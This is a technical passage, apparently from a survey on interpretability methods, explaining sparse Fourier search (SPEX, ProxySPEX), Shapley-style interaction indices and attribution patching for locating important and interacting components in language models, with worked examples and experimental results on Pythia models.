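This is a familiar problem in digital communication, where a receiver must work out from a few check bits which parts of a message arrived wrong. SPEX takes its sets from BCH codes, a standard family of error-correcting codes, and uses their usual decoder. About t log n sets are enough to give every group of up to t inputs a different signature. The decoder also tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when noise or smaller coefficients in the same bin outweigh the main one. Kang and colleagues prove that it succeeds if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. They set t to 5, so the basic decoder can correct three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. A refinement that accounts for how clear each sign is can sometimes do better.

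This lemma covers a single bin. There is no theorem about when SPEX as a whole finds all the large coefficients, and the SPEX paper leaves the theoretical analysis to future work. The paper also reports that the 2014 algorithm SPEX builds on, when left unmodified, failed on every problem tried.

The number of queries is roughly 3 × 256 × t log n. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 20,000 for 100 inputs and interactions of up to order five, of which there are 79 million. Because the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, going from 100 inputs to 1,000 raises it by only half. The number of bins limits the method instead, since a function with thousands of large coefficients would overfill them.

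### What SPEX finds in model inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, with up to about 1,000 words or sentences as inputs. They used R² to measure how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output on new random masks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On short texts, SPEX did about as well as methods that list every interaction. On long texts, where listing every interaction is impossible, it predicted the outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately.

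These masks remove about half of the text, so a high R² only shows a good fit on heavily damaged prompts. A direct intervention is better evidence that an interaction matters on the intact prompt. In the one example, researchers gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. Scores for individual words attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with synonyms changed little. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

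### Reading interactions from a fitted proxy

Twenty thousand queries per prompt are still too many for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by fitting a cheap substitute to the model's scores and reading the interactions from the substitute:

1. Mask a random half of the inputs, query the model, and repeat with new masks.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the results. Each decision tree asks whether particular inputs are present and ends in a number. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and their sum predicts the score.
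3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, which requires no more queries.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough on two tasks. If it improves the predictions, refit their values to the original scores.

A small tree shows how the third step works. Suppose A and B are jointly necessary. The tree first splits on A and predicts 0 if A is absent. If A is present, it splits on B and predicts 1 if B is present and 0 if not. The coefficients of the branch without A are all zero. The branch with A has two non-zero coefficients, ½ for the constant and −½ for B. When the branches are combined, each coefficient that doesn't involve A is half the sum of the corresponding branch coefficients, and each one that does is half their difference (absent minus present). This gives ¼ for the constant, −¼ for A, −¼ for B and ¼ for the pair, which is the Fourier transform of an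 AND of two components.

The trees need few queries because they build interactions one input at a time. A tree splits first on an input that matters on average, then on a second input that matters within each branch, and so on. This works well if the model's interactions form a hierarchy, in which the subsets of an important group are important too.

Butler and colleagues measured this with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest Fourier coefficients, they removed one member at a time from its set and computed the fraction of the resulting sets whose coefficients were also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these fractions. For example, if the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1. The pair scores ½ because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the average is ⅞. On 20 examples each from a sentiment task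 and an image-captioning task, the rate was consistently above 80%.

Part of this hierarchy may come from the Fourier basis. A single jointly necessary group of five produces 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, and so gives a rate of 100%. The measurement also used only the coefficients that SPEX recovered when run until R² exceeded 0.9. The variance left unexplained, less than a tenth, could include a group without important subsets.

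On the same two tasks, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold and fivefold, because fitting the trees takes time as well. Across four datasets, its predictions were also 15% to 25% better than those of an additive Lasso fit, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries for n inputs. They took this formula from compressed sensing as a rule of thumb and note that its theorems do not directly apply. (They also ran ProxySPEX on attention heads, a few layers at a time.)

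### When the hierarchy is missing

The method does worse when the hierarchy is absent. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random groups of five inputs, with one Fourier coefficient for each group and none for its subsets. The boosted trees predicted this function poorly, even though it is very sparse.

A group can have a hierarchy in one basis but not in another. The table gives the coefficients for each component, each pair and the triple in four groups of three. The Fourier columns show absolute values.

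| Group | Möbius, intact: single, pair, triple | Möbius, ablated: single, pair, triple | Fourier: single, pair, triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly necessary | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ |
| Backup | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ |
| Any two are enough | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 1, −2 | ¼, 0, ¼ |
| Parity | 1, −2, 4 | 1, −2, 4 | 0, 0, ½ |

The backup group has no hierarchy when measured by ablation from the intact model, because ablating one or two of its members does nothing. Its hierarchy is complete in the Fourier basis, where the effect of masking a component is averaged over the states of the others. When half of the components are masked at random, B and C are both absent a quarter of the time, and in those cases the behaviour depends on A. Masking A therefore lowers the score by ¼ on average, so a tree can split on A, then on B among the cases without A, and finally on C.

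For the parity group, masking A raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the average effect is zero, even after a split on B. If each split in a tree is chosen for its immediate benefit, there is no reason to split on any of the three.

The direct subset rate is only a rough guide to which groups the trees can find. For example, if any two of three components are enough, none of the pairs within the triple is important in the Fourier basis. But masking component A still lowers the score by ½ on average, and each later split also helps, so a tree can learn the function easily.

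The size of a backup group matters as much as hierarchy. In a group of ten, the other nine members are all absent in only 1 of 512 random queries, so the average effect of masking the tenth is 0.002. Lighter masking shrinks the effect further. If each query masks only 5% of components, even a member of a backup group of three has an average effect of only 0.0025. Masking half the components makes backup groups easier to detect. This is harmless enough for words in a prompt, but masking half the attention heads may disrupt the model too much.

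Even when the coefficients of the proxy trees are calculated exactly, they can differ from the model's, because the trees only approximate the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, ProxySHAP, to correct for this. It computes interaction indices, which are weighted averages of an interaction over different contexts. These indices are linear, so the model's index equals the trees' index plus the index of the trees' error. ProxySHAP estimates the second part from the same queries. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, although many of the models were boosted trees, which favours a proxy of the same kind.

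The correction is not always worth making. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of a corrected estimate is at most of order n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries. The proof requires new queries for the correction, but reusing the old ones worked better in their experiments. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 components, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1). For 1,024 heads, the second condition means far more than a thousand queries for pairs and far more than a million for triples.

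## Axioms for sharing credit: Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

ProxySHAP estimates interaction indices, which divide a model's score among components and groups of components up to a chosen size. Several such indices exist, and they can divide the same score differently. They all extend the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a payoff among cooperating players.

For a neural network, the players are the components and the payoff is F(T), the score when only the components in T are intact. Imagine ablating everything and then restoring the components one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in score when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

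φ(i) = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] · (F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T)), summed over all sets T without i,

where n is the number of components and t is the size of T.

In a jointly necessary triple, the score changes only when the third member returns. Each member comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In a backup triple, the first member to return gets all the credit, and each again averages 1/3. Three independent components that each contribute 1/3 also have Shapley values of 1/3. The Shapley value therefore reveals backup components, which single ablations miss, but it can't distinguish these three mechanisms.

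### Four axioms are not enough

For single components, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Their versions for groups of up to k components are:

- **Linearity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each group's value is the sum of its values for those two.
- **Symmetry:** components that affect the score in exactly the same way get the same values.
- **Dummy:** a component that never changes the score gets zero, and so does every group that contains it.
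- **Efficiency:** the values of all groups add up to the score of the intact model minus the score with everything ablated.

Tsai and colleagues explain that these axioms no longer determine a unique rule once pairs get values too. Suppose A, B and C are jointly necessary, nothing else in the model matters, and k = 2. The dummy axiom allows non-zero values only for these three components and their three pairs. Symmetry requires the components to share one value a and the pairs to share one value b. Efficiency then requires 3a + 3b = 1, which has infinitely many solutions, including a = 1/3, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1/3.

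Linearity does not restrict how to divide the credit for a group of jointly necessary components. Any score is a sum, weighted by Möbius coefficients, of simple scores that each equal 1 when all the components in one group are present and 0 otherwise. Any rule for dividing the credit for these simple scores therefore extends linearly to all scores.

The axioms also take the function F as given. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) note that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice. They describe a method by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the way to remove parts, and the weights for combining the results. Zeroing a head and patching it from another prompt produce two different functions, so the same head can have a different Shapley value under each, and both values are correct.

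### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues extend the random orders to groups. At order 2, the value of a single component i is F({i}) − F(∅), the change from restoring i alone while everything else is ablated. The value of a pair i and j is its interaction averaged over all orders. For each order, the interaction is computed with the components that return before both i and j intact and all others outside the pair ablated.

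In general, groups smaller than k get their Möbius coefficients, and a group S of exactly k components gets

(k/n) Σ δ_S F(T) / C(n − 1, t), summed over all sets T without members of S.

Here δ_S F(T) is the interaction of S when T is intact and the other components outside S are ablated. For k = 1, the formula gives the Shapley value.

The index follows from the four axioms and a fifth, the interaction-distribution axiom. When a score depends only on whether one group is completely intact, this axiom forbids giving any of that group's credit to smaller groups with fewer than k members. If the group has t ≥ k members, all its credit must therefore go to its subsets of size k. Symmetry requires equal shares, so each subset gets 1/C(t, k). Linearity then determines the values for every other score.

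The "Taylor" in Shapley-Taylor refers to the Taylor series. The values below order k correspond to derivatives at the fully ablated model, and those at order k to the remainder.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues object to measuring the lower orders only from the fully ablated state. In their example, 11 people work on a task that one person cannot do alone. A team of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't get along. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody achieves anything alone. The 55 pairs then share the full team's output of 5.5, so each pair gets +0.1. This positive score suggests that working together helps, even though each pair reduces the team's output by 0.1.

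Their own index, Faith-Shap, treats the values as a prediction. The predicted score for a set T is the sum of the values of all groups of up to k components inside T, plus a constant for the fully ablated model. Faith-Shap chooses the values that minimise

Σ μ(T) · (F(T) − predicted score)², with μ(T) = (n − 1) / (C(n, t) · t · (n − t)),

over all sets T except the empty and the full one. On those two the prediction must be exact, which ensures efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that a weighted fit of this kind satisfies all four axioms only with these weights, up to a constant factor. For k = 1, the fit gives the Shapley value. In the example of the 11 people, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the rule that generated the scores.

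### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens axiomatised an older extension in 1999. It replaces efficiency with a recursive axiom, under which the value of a pair is one member's Shapley value when the other is always intact, minus that member's Shapley value when the other is always ablated.

In a jointly necessary triple, A has a Shapley value of 1/2 if B is always intact, because A and C are then a jointly necessary pair, and a value of 0 if B is always ablated. The pair of A and B gets the difference, 1/2. The three pairs together get 3/2, and the Shapley values of the single components sum to 1, so the total is 5/2, although the score never exceeds 1. The excess depends on the size of the group, and Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the pairs in a jointly necessary group of ten sum to 5.

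### The triple in full

Shapley-Taylor gives A a value of 0 at order 2, because restoring A alone leaves the score at 0. The interaction of A and B is 0 when C is ablated and 1 when C is intact. C is restored before both A and B in a third of the possible sequences, so the pair's average interaction is 1/3. By symmetry, each individual component gets 0 and each pair gets 1/3.

For Faith-Shap, call the values a and b again. The prediction is a with one component intact and 2a + b with two, and the true score is 0 in both cases. The weights of these six states are equal, so the fit minimises

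3a² + 3(2a + b)².

The fit must be exact for the intact model, so b = 1/3 − a, and the expression becomes 3a² + 3(a + 1/3)². This is smallest at a = −1/6, so Faith-Shap gives each component −1/6 and each pair b = 1/2. The values add up to 1 under both indices, since 3 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 = 1 for Shapley-Taylor and 3 × (−1/6) + 3 × 1/2 = 1 for Faith-Shap.

| Components intact | True score | Sum of Shapley-Taylor values | Sum of Faith-Shap values |
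|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| any two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors sum to 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap.

The Shapley-Taylor values show that no component raises the score alone and that three overlapping pairs matter equally. This suggests a triple, but three separate pairwise interactions worth 1/3 each would produce the same values. Ablating C would distinguish the two cases, since the score would fall to 0 for the triple and to 1/3 for the separate pairs.

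Faith-Shap gives the pairs larger values, so they are easier to notice. The −1/6 for each component only offsets these pair values, which would otherwise make the predictions too high. It is easy to misread as a sign that each component harms the behaviour, but none ever does.

At order 2, neither index can score the triple {A, B, C}, because only single components and pairs receive scores. At order 3, both give the triple 1 and everything else 0, but a researcher rarely knows in advance which order is high enough. The order-2 pair scores also shrink as the group grows. For a jointly necessary group of ten components, Shapley-Taylor gives each of the 45 pairs 0.022, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.055 and each component −0.145.

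The same calculations for other groups of three show what else an order-2 list can confuse:

| Mechanism | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor: single, pair | Faith-Shap: single, pair | Shapley interaction index: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly necessary | 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Backup | 1/3 | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Any two are enough | 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 0 |

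Shapley-Taylor gives the same values to a triple that needs all its members and a triple that needs any two. Faith-Shap distinguishes these cases, but it gives the second triple the same values as three independent components. This happens because the interaction between two of its members changes sign with the state of the third, and Faith-Shap averages it to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for producing the same zero.

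### Defining an index does not make it cheap

Axioms only determine what to report about a function once it is known, so they don't help find the large interactions in an unknown function. The formulas for all three indices use every set of components, so computing exact values generally takes 2^n queries, except in cases such as when the score is known to contain only low-order interactions.

The number of groups of up to d components grows as n^d for a model with n components, so even listing a value for every group can be impractical. In their text experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this by choosing a few influential words with a gradient method, then calculating the index exactly for those words. For network components, that shortcut could discard important groups, because a dormant backup can have the same gradient as an irrelevant component.

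### Estimating the values from samples

The simplest estimator samples random orders. It is very inefficient for the Shapley interaction index because each order provides information only about groups whose members return consecutively. With 1,024 heads, one order covers 1,023 of the 523,776 pairs.

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the indices so that every query updates the estimate for every group. For a pair, a query counts positively if both members are intact or both are ablated, and negatively if only one is intact. Its weight depends on how many components are intact. The estimate is right on average and converges to the true value. The probability that it is off by more than ε after K queries is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of one weighted score. For Faith-Shap, the method works only for groups of the highest order.

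The weakness is σ², which grows with the number of components. ProxySHAP corrects its trees with an estimate of this kind, so the same variance bound applies: for the Shapley interaction index, with scores between 0 and 1, it is of order n/K for pairs and n²/K for triples. Thies and colleagues also prove a bound of order log n / K for single components, and matching lower bounds. Ignoring the constants, a standard error of 0.05 with 1,024 heads would take:

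| Group size | Queries for a standard error of 0.05 | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 410,000 | 523,776 |
| 3 | 419 million | 178 million |

Without further assumptions about the function, sampling therefore takes about as many measurements for pairs and triples as testing every group once. Sampling estimates an average over contexts, whereas a direct test uses only the intact model.

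*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the variance by grouping the queries for each pair according to which of its members are intact and how many other components are intact. It averages the scores within each group and then combines the averages. This helps if scores within a group are similar. For a pair, the expected squared error is at most 2/B times the sum of the variances within these groups, where B is the number of queries left after a warm-up.

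The warm-up makes the guarantee unusable for large models. It takes one query for each group of queries whose average the method estimates, or about 2.1 billion for the pairs among 1,024 heads. In practice the algorithm runs without the warm-up. On an image cut into 16 patches, 5,000 queries gave values that looked almost identical to the exact ones, which took 65,536 queries.

Regression is often more accurate than sampling. Tsai and colleagues estimate Faith-Shap by fitting its values to a sample of sets. On movie reviews of 15 words, this took 887 queries to bring the average squared error for pairs below 0.001. Sampling random orders took 2,781 queries for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Fumagalli and colleagues also found regression better than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap on a language model, but worse on an artificial function with 30 inputs. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024)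 extends regression to the Shapley interaction index by solving a separate problem for each order, and its estimates converge to the true values. However, a regression needs enough queries to fit a coefficient for every group.

The 2026 estimators first fit a model of the interactions. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), including about 1,000 interactions reduced the squared error of the Shapley values by a factor of at least 6 on every function tested, and by a factor of 62 on one. Modelling interactions can therefore be worthwhile even when only individual scores are needed.

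ProxySHAP, which fits boosted trees, can calculate any of the indices exactly from the trees. A group can have a non-zero value only if all its members appear on one path from the root of a tree to a leaf, so the method doesn't need to list every group. Without its correction step, the method runs on more than 1,000 inputs. The correction gives nearly every group a non-zero value, so the method has to list the groups again, which takes on the order of n^k work.

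| Estimator | Guarantee | Largest reported tests |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ | right on average; bound on the chance of a large error | 14 words or image regions; 30 artificial inputs |
| SVARM-IQ | right on average; bound on the squared error after a warm-up | 16 image patches |
| ProxySHAP | variance bound for the correction, if it uses new queries | over 1,000 inputs |

The tests of SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on real models are small because calculating the exact values for n inputs takes 2^n queries. SHAP-IQ's largest budget was 16,384 queries, enough to test every subset of 14 inputs. Thies and colleagues calculate exact values by testing every subset only up to 25 inputs. For larger problems, they mostly rely on models such as tree ensembles, whose structure makes the exact values easy to calculate. Accuracy in these tests is weak evidence of accuracy on a thousand attention heads, where nobody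 can calculate the exact values.

### One transform, every index

Sparse transforms avoid most of this cost when their assumptions hold. Once a search such as SPEX or ProxySPEX has recovered the large Fourier coefficients, every index follows by arithmetic, with no more queries. Butler and colleagues list the formulas. With c(S) for the Fourier coefficient of S, three of them are:

- Möbius coefficient of T: (−2)^|T| Σ c(S), over all S that contain T.
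- Shapley value of i: −2 Σ c(S)/|S|, over all S of odd size that contain i.
- Shapley-Taylor value of a group T of the highest order k: the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all S that contain T, each divided by C(|S|, k).

In the jointly necessary triple, each component has a Fourier coefficient of −1/8, each pair +1/8 and the triple −1/8. The Möbius coefficient of the triple is (−8) × (−1/8) = 1, and that of each pair is 4 × (1/8 − 1/8) = 0. The Shapley value of A is −2 × (−1/8 − 1/24) = 1/3. The Shapley-Taylor value of each pair is 0 + 1/3 = 1/3. In Faith-Shap, the triple's Möbius coefficient adds 1/2 to the value of each pair and −1/6 to the value of each component.

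The list of Möbius coefficients already identifies the triple, and converting it to an order-2 index loses that information. In a search for groups, an index is therefore at most a summary to compute afterwards. The conversion also can't repair a failed search. If the search missed the triple's own Fourier coefficient, the triple's Möbius coefficient would come out as 0 instead of 1.

### Too much weight on broken models

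A more basic objection is that the indices average over all subsets, and most subsets leave a model too damaged to be informative. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, make the weighting explicit for the Shapley interaction index. They write a pair's value as

I(i, j) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), for m from 0 to n − 2,

where I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the average interaction when exactly m other components are intact. Every m counts equally. In a model with 1,024 heads, a state with 10 other heads intact therefore matters as much as one with 1,010. Bair and colleagues, by contrast, never ablated more than a few per cent of the heads in their final searches.

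One can work out the weights of the other indices from their formulas. For a pair among 1,024 heads at order 2, they are:

| Index | Weight on states with over half of the other heads ablated | Weight on states with at least 95% of them intact |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 50% | 5% |
| Faith-Shap | 50% | 0.8% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 75% | 0.3% |
| Shapley-Taylor over ablated components | 25% | 10% |

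In the last row, the ablated components are the players, so the random order starts from the intact model and removes components one by one. The value of a single component is then its ordinary single effect with the sign reversed. Faith-Shap's weights stay the same under this reversal.

Defenders of the indices can answer that some damage to the model is necessary, because a member of a backup group matters only when all the other members are removed. An index computed only from nearly intact models would therefore miss large backup groups. Restricting the players to a few dozen candidate heads also limits the damage, but, as in hypergraph learning, it misses groups with members outside that set.

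Activation patching also helps because, if the components cover the whole network, patching all of them reproduces an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt. The model is then in a normal state when either none or all of the components are patched, but patching only some of them can still produce states unlike anything it normally computes.

The weights can also be changed. Tsai and colleagues show that a weighted fit satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom if the weights correspond to keeping each component intact independently with the same probability. Setting that probability to 95% would concentrate the fit on models with few components ablated. It would give up only efficiency, which matters for dividing credit but not for finding groups. The queries would then be the problem, because such light ablations rarely include a whole group.

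## Experiments on the cost of finding important components

Proofs about search methods rely on assumptions, such as additive effects, that may not hold in a trained network, so we need experiments to find out how well the methods work. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared three ways of finding the most important components of a language model: patching them one at a time, patching them in groups, and estimating their effects with attribution patching. Attribution patching needed the fewest runs of the model, and two papers from 2026 made its estimates more accurate. But all of this work looks for components with large individual effects, so it is weak evidence about how to find interactions.

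### Counting the runs needed to verify the top components

The four models come from Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, and have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. In some experiments, each neuron at each position of the prompt counts as a separate component. Others use the parts of attention heads. A head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the results into attention weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to mix value vectors into an output. Each of these four vectors is a component, again at each position. (The query vectors have nothing to do with the queries of a search.)

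Components this small make the search large. Pythia-2.8B has 327,680 neurons, so a prompt of seven tokens (words or pieces of words) gives about 2.3 million components.

In one prompt pair, the model must name the country Barcelona is in, and the corrupted version uses Beijing instead. In another, the clean sentence begins "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". In the corrupted sentence, Ashley gives the drink, which changes the answer from Jessica to Michael. A control pair consists of two unrelated passages of ordinary text. One larger set has 120 pairs of sentences about names, and another has 100 pairs in which the next word is "a" or "an". The score is the log probability the model gives to the correct next word.

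Each method estimates the effect of every component, and the researcher then verifies the components by patching them one at a time, starting with the largest estimate. The cost of finding the top K is the total number of forward passes, including those used for the estimates, by the time the researcher has patched all K components with the largest true effects. For example, if a method uses 3 passes for its estimates and ranks the three most important components 1st, 2nd and 40th, finding all three takes 43 passes. Someone who already knew the correct order would need only 3.

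With this measure, overestimating an unimportant component wastes one pass, but underestimating an important one can waste thousands. The measure also assumes that the researcher stops as soon as the search has found the true top K. In practice, the researcher doesn't know the true top K and so can't tell when to stop.

### Three ways to patch in groups

The simplest baseline patches components one at a time in random order. With 2.3 million components, it takes 1.1 million queries on average to reach the most important one. The three group methods are meant to need fewer queries, and they rely on the assumption that a set's effect is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects.

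**Random subsets.** Each query patches a random set that includes every component with probability p. The estimate for component n is a difference of two averages:

Î(n) = (average effect of the sets that contain n) − (average effect of the sets that do not).

If effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages in expectation and cancel out. Kramár and colleagues prove that if pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by p times the sum of n's interactions with all other components. They used 1% and 3% for p because larger values did worse.

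This error is small for a single pair, as in the additive fits of compressed sensing at low density, but it adds up when a component interacts with many others. If p is 1% and a component has an interaction of 0.01 with each of 2,000 others, its estimate is 0.2 too high.

Noise is probably the larger problem. At 1%, each set contains about 23,000 of the 2.3 million neurons, so any single neuron's effect has to be distinguished from the effects of all the others. After 10,000 queries, a given neuron has been in about 100 sets, so the standard error of its estimate is about a tenth of the usual spread between sets. If the errors are normally distributed, about 6,000 unimportant neurons will have estimates more than three standard errors from zero by chance, and each may need a verification pass.

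The fixed-block method randomly divides the components into blocks of equal size, patches each block once, and then verifies the members of the blocks with the largest effects. Kramár and colleagues tried block sizes from 2 to 250. Smaller blocks require more queries, while larger ones contain more unimportant members that the researcher has to verify. Even with 250 neurons per block, 2.3 million neurons require about 9,200 queries before verification begins.

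Hierarchical splitting groups the components into nested blocks, down to single components. At each step, the search splits the block with the largest measured effect. This is adaptive group testing with numerical results, similar to binary splitting but with three parts per block. If only one of N components mattered, finding it with B parts per block would take about B · log N / log B queries, which is smallest at B = 3 among whole numbers.

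Kramár and colleagues tried at most twelve levels, which group 2.3 million neurons into five top-level blocks. Finding a single important neuron would then take at most 5 + 12 × 3 = 41 queries. The method moves blocks with small effects to the back of the queue instead of ruling them out, as classical group testing would, so a misleading measurement delays the discovery of a component but does not prevent it.

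### Why attribution patching won

All three group methods beat patching in random order. Attribution patching beat all three, mainly because a backward pass returns a separate number for each of the 2.3 million neurons, while a patching query returns only one number, however many components it alters. The backward pass also leaves the rest of the model intact, so the effects of other components do not get mixed in.

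A serious problem for the group methods is that a block's total effect may not show whether it contains important neurons. If one neuron has an effect of +0.3 and another in the same block has −0.3, the block appears to have no effect, and the search leaves both for later. But 250 neurons with effects of 0.001 add up to 0.25, so the search may use 250 queries on a block with no important neurons. A top-level block contains about a fifth of all neurons, so the total can easily hide one neuron's effect. The 41 queries in the ideal case are therefore a poor guide to the number needed for a real model.

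Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the two unrelated passages, so it does not seem to require a carefully matched prompt pair. It also remained ahead on the larger sets of prompts. Random subsets do relatively better there because each query can use a different prompt pair, whereas blocks have to be patched again for every pair.

The advantage of a linear estimate may not extend to coarser components. It suits neurons and parts of heads because their effects are small and close to linear. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary patching if there is enough compute. Otherwise, they suggest patching components in blocks for a single prompt pair and in random subsets for many pairs.

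### Two ways to miss an important component

Estimates can rank components well even when they are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared the gradient estimates with exact patching for each connection between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, the connections with the largest estimates matched the known circuits better than the connections found by slower searches.

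What matters for finding components is that no important one gets a tiny estimate. Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which this happens.

The gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of patching when attention is saturated, meaning that a head puts nearly all its weight on one position. A small change in a key or query vector then hardly affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, but patching can change the vector enough to shift the weights substantially. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first position's score minus the second's. On the clean prompt s is 8, which gives a weight of 0.9997 and a slope of only 0.0003. If patching lowers s to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003.

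The fix is to calculate the attention weights exactly for the patched vector and use the gradient only for what comes after. This takes less computation than two forward passes for all keys and queries together. Keys are harder because each one can affect the weights at every later position. The method still needs little computation because changing one key alters only one score per query vector, so the weights on all other positions keep the same proportions to each other.

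A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can partly cancel. For example, a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 add up to 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small.

The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the component's whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking any of 30 others gives 0.01. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, so the method divides by 31 instead of 32. The average is 1.30/31, or 0.042, which is still too low but moves the component up the ranking.

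As evidence that cancellation occurs, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low estimate, the cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

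AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. It missed only a small minority of components, fewer than the plain version did. GradDrop needs up to one backward pass per layer, which is worthwhile mainly for single prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend only the attention repair for heads on a set of prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

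On the sentences about names, AtP* did notably worse at predicting the effect of restoring components in a corrupted run, and this result remains unexplained. The weakness matters for finding backup components, since restoring can reveal them when ablation does not.

### A bound on what is still missing

Because no repair is complete, Kramár and colleagues also test how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the 1,024 components with the largest AtP* estimates and use random subsets to check the rest.

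An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that an effect is zero. This one starts from the hypothesis that a component has an effect of at least θ, and asks how likely the observed difference between the two averages would then be. If the data reject the hypothesis for every remaining component, none of them has an effect as large as θ, at the chosen confidence level. The smallest θ for which this works is the bound. (The test is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with different variances.)

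In one experiment, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, which had no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew. On a set of prompts, the test takes much less computation than verifying 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

The bound relies on additivity and can be wrong without it. In a jointly necessary group of 101 components, each has a single effect of 1. But if each query patches 1% of all components, patching one member of the group makes a difference only when the other 100 are all intact, which happens 37% of the time. The estimated effect is therefore 0.37, and with enough samples the test would rule out the true value of 1. General damage has the same consequence, because once the behaviour is gone, patching any further component seems to have no effect.

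### Adding a curvature term

Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimates were to the true effects, only how well they ranked the components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked at the size of the errors and tried to correct them with the next term of the Taylor expansion. If patching changes a component's activation by δ, the corrected estimate is

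δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that activation. A Hessian-vector product supplies Hδ without computing all of H. For one component, this takes one more backward pass than attribution patching.

H has to describe the curvature of the entire part of the network after the component. Using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, larger than the errors with no correction. The two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated.

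A single correction can still fail when the change is large, because it uses derivatives only at the clean run. In the example of saturated attention, it raises the predicted fall in weight from 0.003 to 0.02, but the true fall is 0.88. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one. With five steps, the predicted fall is 0.95, which is close to the true value. In general, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

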